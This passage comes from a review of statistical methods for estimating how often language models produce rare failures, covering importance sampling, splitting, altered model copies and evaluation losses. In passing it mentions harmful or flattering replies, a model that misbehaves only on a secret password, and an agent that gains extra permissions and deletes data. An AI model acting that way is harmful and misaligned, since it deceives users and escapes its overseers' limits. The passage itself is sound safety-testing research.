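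The other two methods run ordinary prompts, record numbers inside the model and extrapolate from them, without searching for a prompt that produces the target. The simpler one measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score and fits a bell curve to the shortfall. The more complex one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the list of numbers from which the model calculates its final scores into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, so 65,000 runs give about 4 billion combinations. The parcel depot could do the same with label tilt and lamp brightness. If the two are independent, 5,000 photographs supply 25 million plausible pairs, some of which may have the steep tilt and dim light that no single photograph had. If the two parts of the model's numbers are uncorrelated but still dependent, many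 of their combinations would never occur, and the estimate will be wrong however many runs the tester adds.

To get reference rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion. This was affordable because the models are tiny, with one, two or four layers. They scored each estimate with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on *r*, the estimate divided by the true rate:

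loss = 1/*r* + ln *r* − 1.

The table gives the average loss over eight prompt distributions, with up to 256 target tokens for each. Lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
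| importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for random testing, which would almost never produce the target within the budget. Importance sampling did best, and the random walk held up better as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. None of the methods was accurate. A loss of 1.48 is equivalent to always guessing about 11 times too high, or nearly 4 times too low.

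Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failures, because a search can be impossible even when the failure rate is easy to calculate. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can recover the input. Finding a prompt that produces a particular code would take impractically long, but the codes are effectively random, so each has a known probability. A real model that misbehaves only when given a secret password would be a similar case.

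### When underestimates cost more

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero whenever it finds no prompt that produces the target, and an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester could not do this in practice, because the true rates are what the tester is trying to find.

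They propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero. For a true rate *p* and an estimate *g*, the loss is proportional to

∫ (*t* − *p*) / (*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, taken from *p* to *g*,

where the small constant *ε* prevents the infinity and *α* sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If *ε* is negligible, *α* = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and *α* = 1.5 treats the two kinds of error alike.

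| Estimate | Loss at *α* = 1.5 | Loss at *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 10 times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

The choice of *α* can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose the first always guesses ten times too high, while the second is exactly right half the time and ten times too low the other half. The second method has the lower average loss at *α* = 1.5 (1.48 against 2.96) but the higher at *α* = 2 (3.35 against 1.40).

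Parulekar and Liu found such a reversal by applying multilevel splitting to the model's internal states instead of to prompts. The graded score is the target token's lead over the most likely other token, which is negative until the target becomes the most likely. The program starts from typical internal states and raises the score threshold until that happens. It can approach the target gradually because internal states can change by any amount, while prompts can change only by whole tokens. To stay close to states that real prompts produce, it samples from a distribution fitted to ordinary runs, with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

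When estimates on Wu and Hilton's benchmark were left unadjusted, both kinds of importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest targets, and the best methods were splitting and recombination. At *α* = 1.5, splitting was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. At *α* = 2, recombination did better than splitting. Underestimates are penalized heavily, which favors recombination because it tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest targets. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from one target to the next, and it was penalized for its underestimates.

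Someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures may well prefer the method that tends to overestimate. The tester could also multiply the less biased method's estimates by a safety factor, which makes the size of the margin explicit. Neither approach gives a guaranteed upper limit. Splitting can reach internal states that no prompt would produce, and the fitted distribution may be wrong in its tails. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to such errors in the tails.

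The reference rates are uncertain too. A target with a true rate of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of 48%. This error is much smaller than those of many of the methods, which are off by a factor of ten or more.

A bigger limitation is that both studies use strings of unrelated words as prompts and define failure as the model producing one particular token. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer worried about that token could simply filter it out.

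### Rare replies to one prompt

Three groups published methods in 2026 for the opposite case, where the prompt is fixed and the unwanted reply is rare: Angell and colleagues; Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*; and Yang, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

| | Angell and colleagues | Dorman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
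|---|---|---|---|
| Rare event | a judge model rates the reply as harmful | a children's story is very hard to read | certain words appear in the reply |
| Size of model | 1 billion parameters or more | 8 million | 120 million and 2.6 billion |
| Source of reference rates | 10,000 random replies per prompt | 4.2 million random stories | token probabilities along random replies |
| Rarest rate they could check | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

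The more realistic the event, the less rare it could be if the researchers wanted to check their answer.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling with a modified copy of the model as the proposal. They change the copy internally so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight its replies to match the original model. To avoid very large weights, they can blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or let the original model take over after the first part of a reply. They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method, using a tenth of the requests.

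Estimates from 1,000 replies per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 replies of the original model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than random sampling. It also worked beyond harmful requests, for flattery and made-up facts in response to leading but innocent questions. The reduction was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

The check is weak for very rare failures. If a request gets a harmful reply once in 100,000 times, there is a 90% chance that 10,000 replies will include no harmful ones, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful replies out of the comparison. In the other 10% of cases, the reference rate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times the true rate. Their lowest estimate, for one request, is 5 in a trillion, but the experiment could not test an estimate that low.

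Dorman and colleagues use a method that needs no altered copy of the model. They study how often a small model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours less readable text. Repeating this many times gives the same kind of exponential tilting that Khandait and colleagues use for control inputs. The researchers ran the program at several strengths of tilt, then used a technique from computational chemistry to combine the results and recover the real frequencies.

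For the same number of generated tokens, this method reached stories many times rarer than any of the 4.2 million random ones. The estimates for the rarest stories are rough, since doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by nearly 100%. In one story, a character's name begins "Trurururu" and the syllable repeats until the text ends. Once such a repetition has started, the model gives it a high probability, although no story in its training data looks like that. A developer could therefore catch many of these failures early by counting repeated tokens, which takes less computation than scoring a finished story.

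The basic method uses only the model's replies, so outsiders could apply it to a commercial model. But it needs a score that changes gradually, and many serious failures can only be scored as having happened or not.

### An altered copy for one-in-a-billion events

Yang and colleagues also draw replies from an altered copy of the model, but they train the copy for each event. Training needs a signal even before the event has ever occurred. If the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the log probability that the copy gives that word at each step, averaged over the steps. This can be calculated for every reply, including those that don't contain the word. Because the signal is separate from the definition of the event, the event can still be defined as a plain yes or no.

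A copy that produces the event all the time can still be a poor proposal. The weight of a reply is a product over all its tokens, so if the original model is just 1.2 times as likely as the copy to choose each of 50 tokens, the weight is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. With *r* for the share of the copy's replies that show the event, Yang and colleagues show that the relative variance of an estimate from *n* replies is

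(1 − *r* + *D*) / (*nr*),

where *D* measures how far the copy's mix of failing replies differs from the original's. With 128 replies, *r* = 30% and *D* = 0, the relative error is 14%. If *D* is 10, it is 53%. Training therefore also penalises the copy for departing from the original at each step. The program strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls too low, and relaxes it when the weights are even.

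The experiments covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were a particular token appearing in a reply of 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers chose these because their true rates are easy to calculate. For each random reply, they add up the probability the model gave the target token at every step until it first appears. If the model gives the token a chance of 1 in 10 billion at each of ten steps, the reply contributes one in a billion, even though the token never appeared. Averaging these sums over many replies gives the rate, with a relative error of about 1% for the rarest events. The researchers did not let the methods they were testing use this shortcut, which doesn't exist for most failures.

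An estimate had to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of repeated attempts. For events on GPT-2 Small with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 50-token replies, compared with 92 million for random sampling. Training the copy took another 38,400 replies and more computation per reply. Including training, random sampling took about 950 times as much computation as the method for 50-token replies and 1,750 times as much for 10-token replies. At stricter accuracy requirements, it still took more than 800 times as much on average.

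These gains apply to single tokens. The table shows the gains on GPT-2 Small when three given words had to appear in a 10-token reply. These figures again account for training, and a figure below 1 means that random sampling was more efficient.

| Event | Rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| three words in a fixed order | 1 in 390 | 0.02 |
| | 1 in 33,000 | 1.4 |
| | 1 in 800,000 | 35 |
| three words in any order | 1 in 150 | 0.007 |
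| | 1 in 12,000 | 0.6 |
| | 1 in 270,000 | 11 |

Rarity explains part of the difference, because training a copy is worthwhile only when random sampling would take a very long time. Events with several words are also harder, because the copy has to cover every order and position in which the words can appear. Real failures, such as an agent deleting a database, can happen in far more ways.

Yang and colleagues also ran the method of Dorman and colleagues on their single-token events, giving it slightly more computation than their own method. The Dorman method handled moderately rare events well but never produced any event rarer than about 1 in 100,000. Yang and colleagues left out the method of Angell and colleagues because it builds the altered copy from examples of the unwanted behaviour, and there are none for events with a probability of one in a billion.

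For a real failure, the tester would have to invent the training signal. Yang and colleagues suggest basing it on something that must happen before the failure can. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the signal could reward any delete command. The signal can be broader than the failure, because the exact definition of the event removes the false alarms afterwards. But if it is too narrow and covers only one of two ways to delete data, the copy may never try the other, and the estimate can be far too low even though the effective sample size looks excellent.

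### From one prompt to all prompts

Even if a tester measures the elicitation probability of each sampled prompt exactly, they can still underestimate the failure rate in real use. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and every other prompt has one of 1 in a billion. The failure rate is then about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the few risky prompts. A random sample of 1,000 real prompts has a 37% chance of including no risky prompts, in which case the estimate would be one in a billion, about 1,000 times too low.

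Angell and colleagues combined their estimates with a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues. They estimated the elicitation probability of each of 7,725 rewritten requests, then used a random 30% of them to predict the highest probability among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split left most requests with rewrites in both groups.

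Jones and colleagues suggest continuing the forecast after release. Developers would track the highest elicitation probability among the prompts users send, and use the fitted line to predict how many more prompts the model can answer before one exceeds a set limit. The sample then comes from real use and grows every day, so the forecast has to extrapolate less far.
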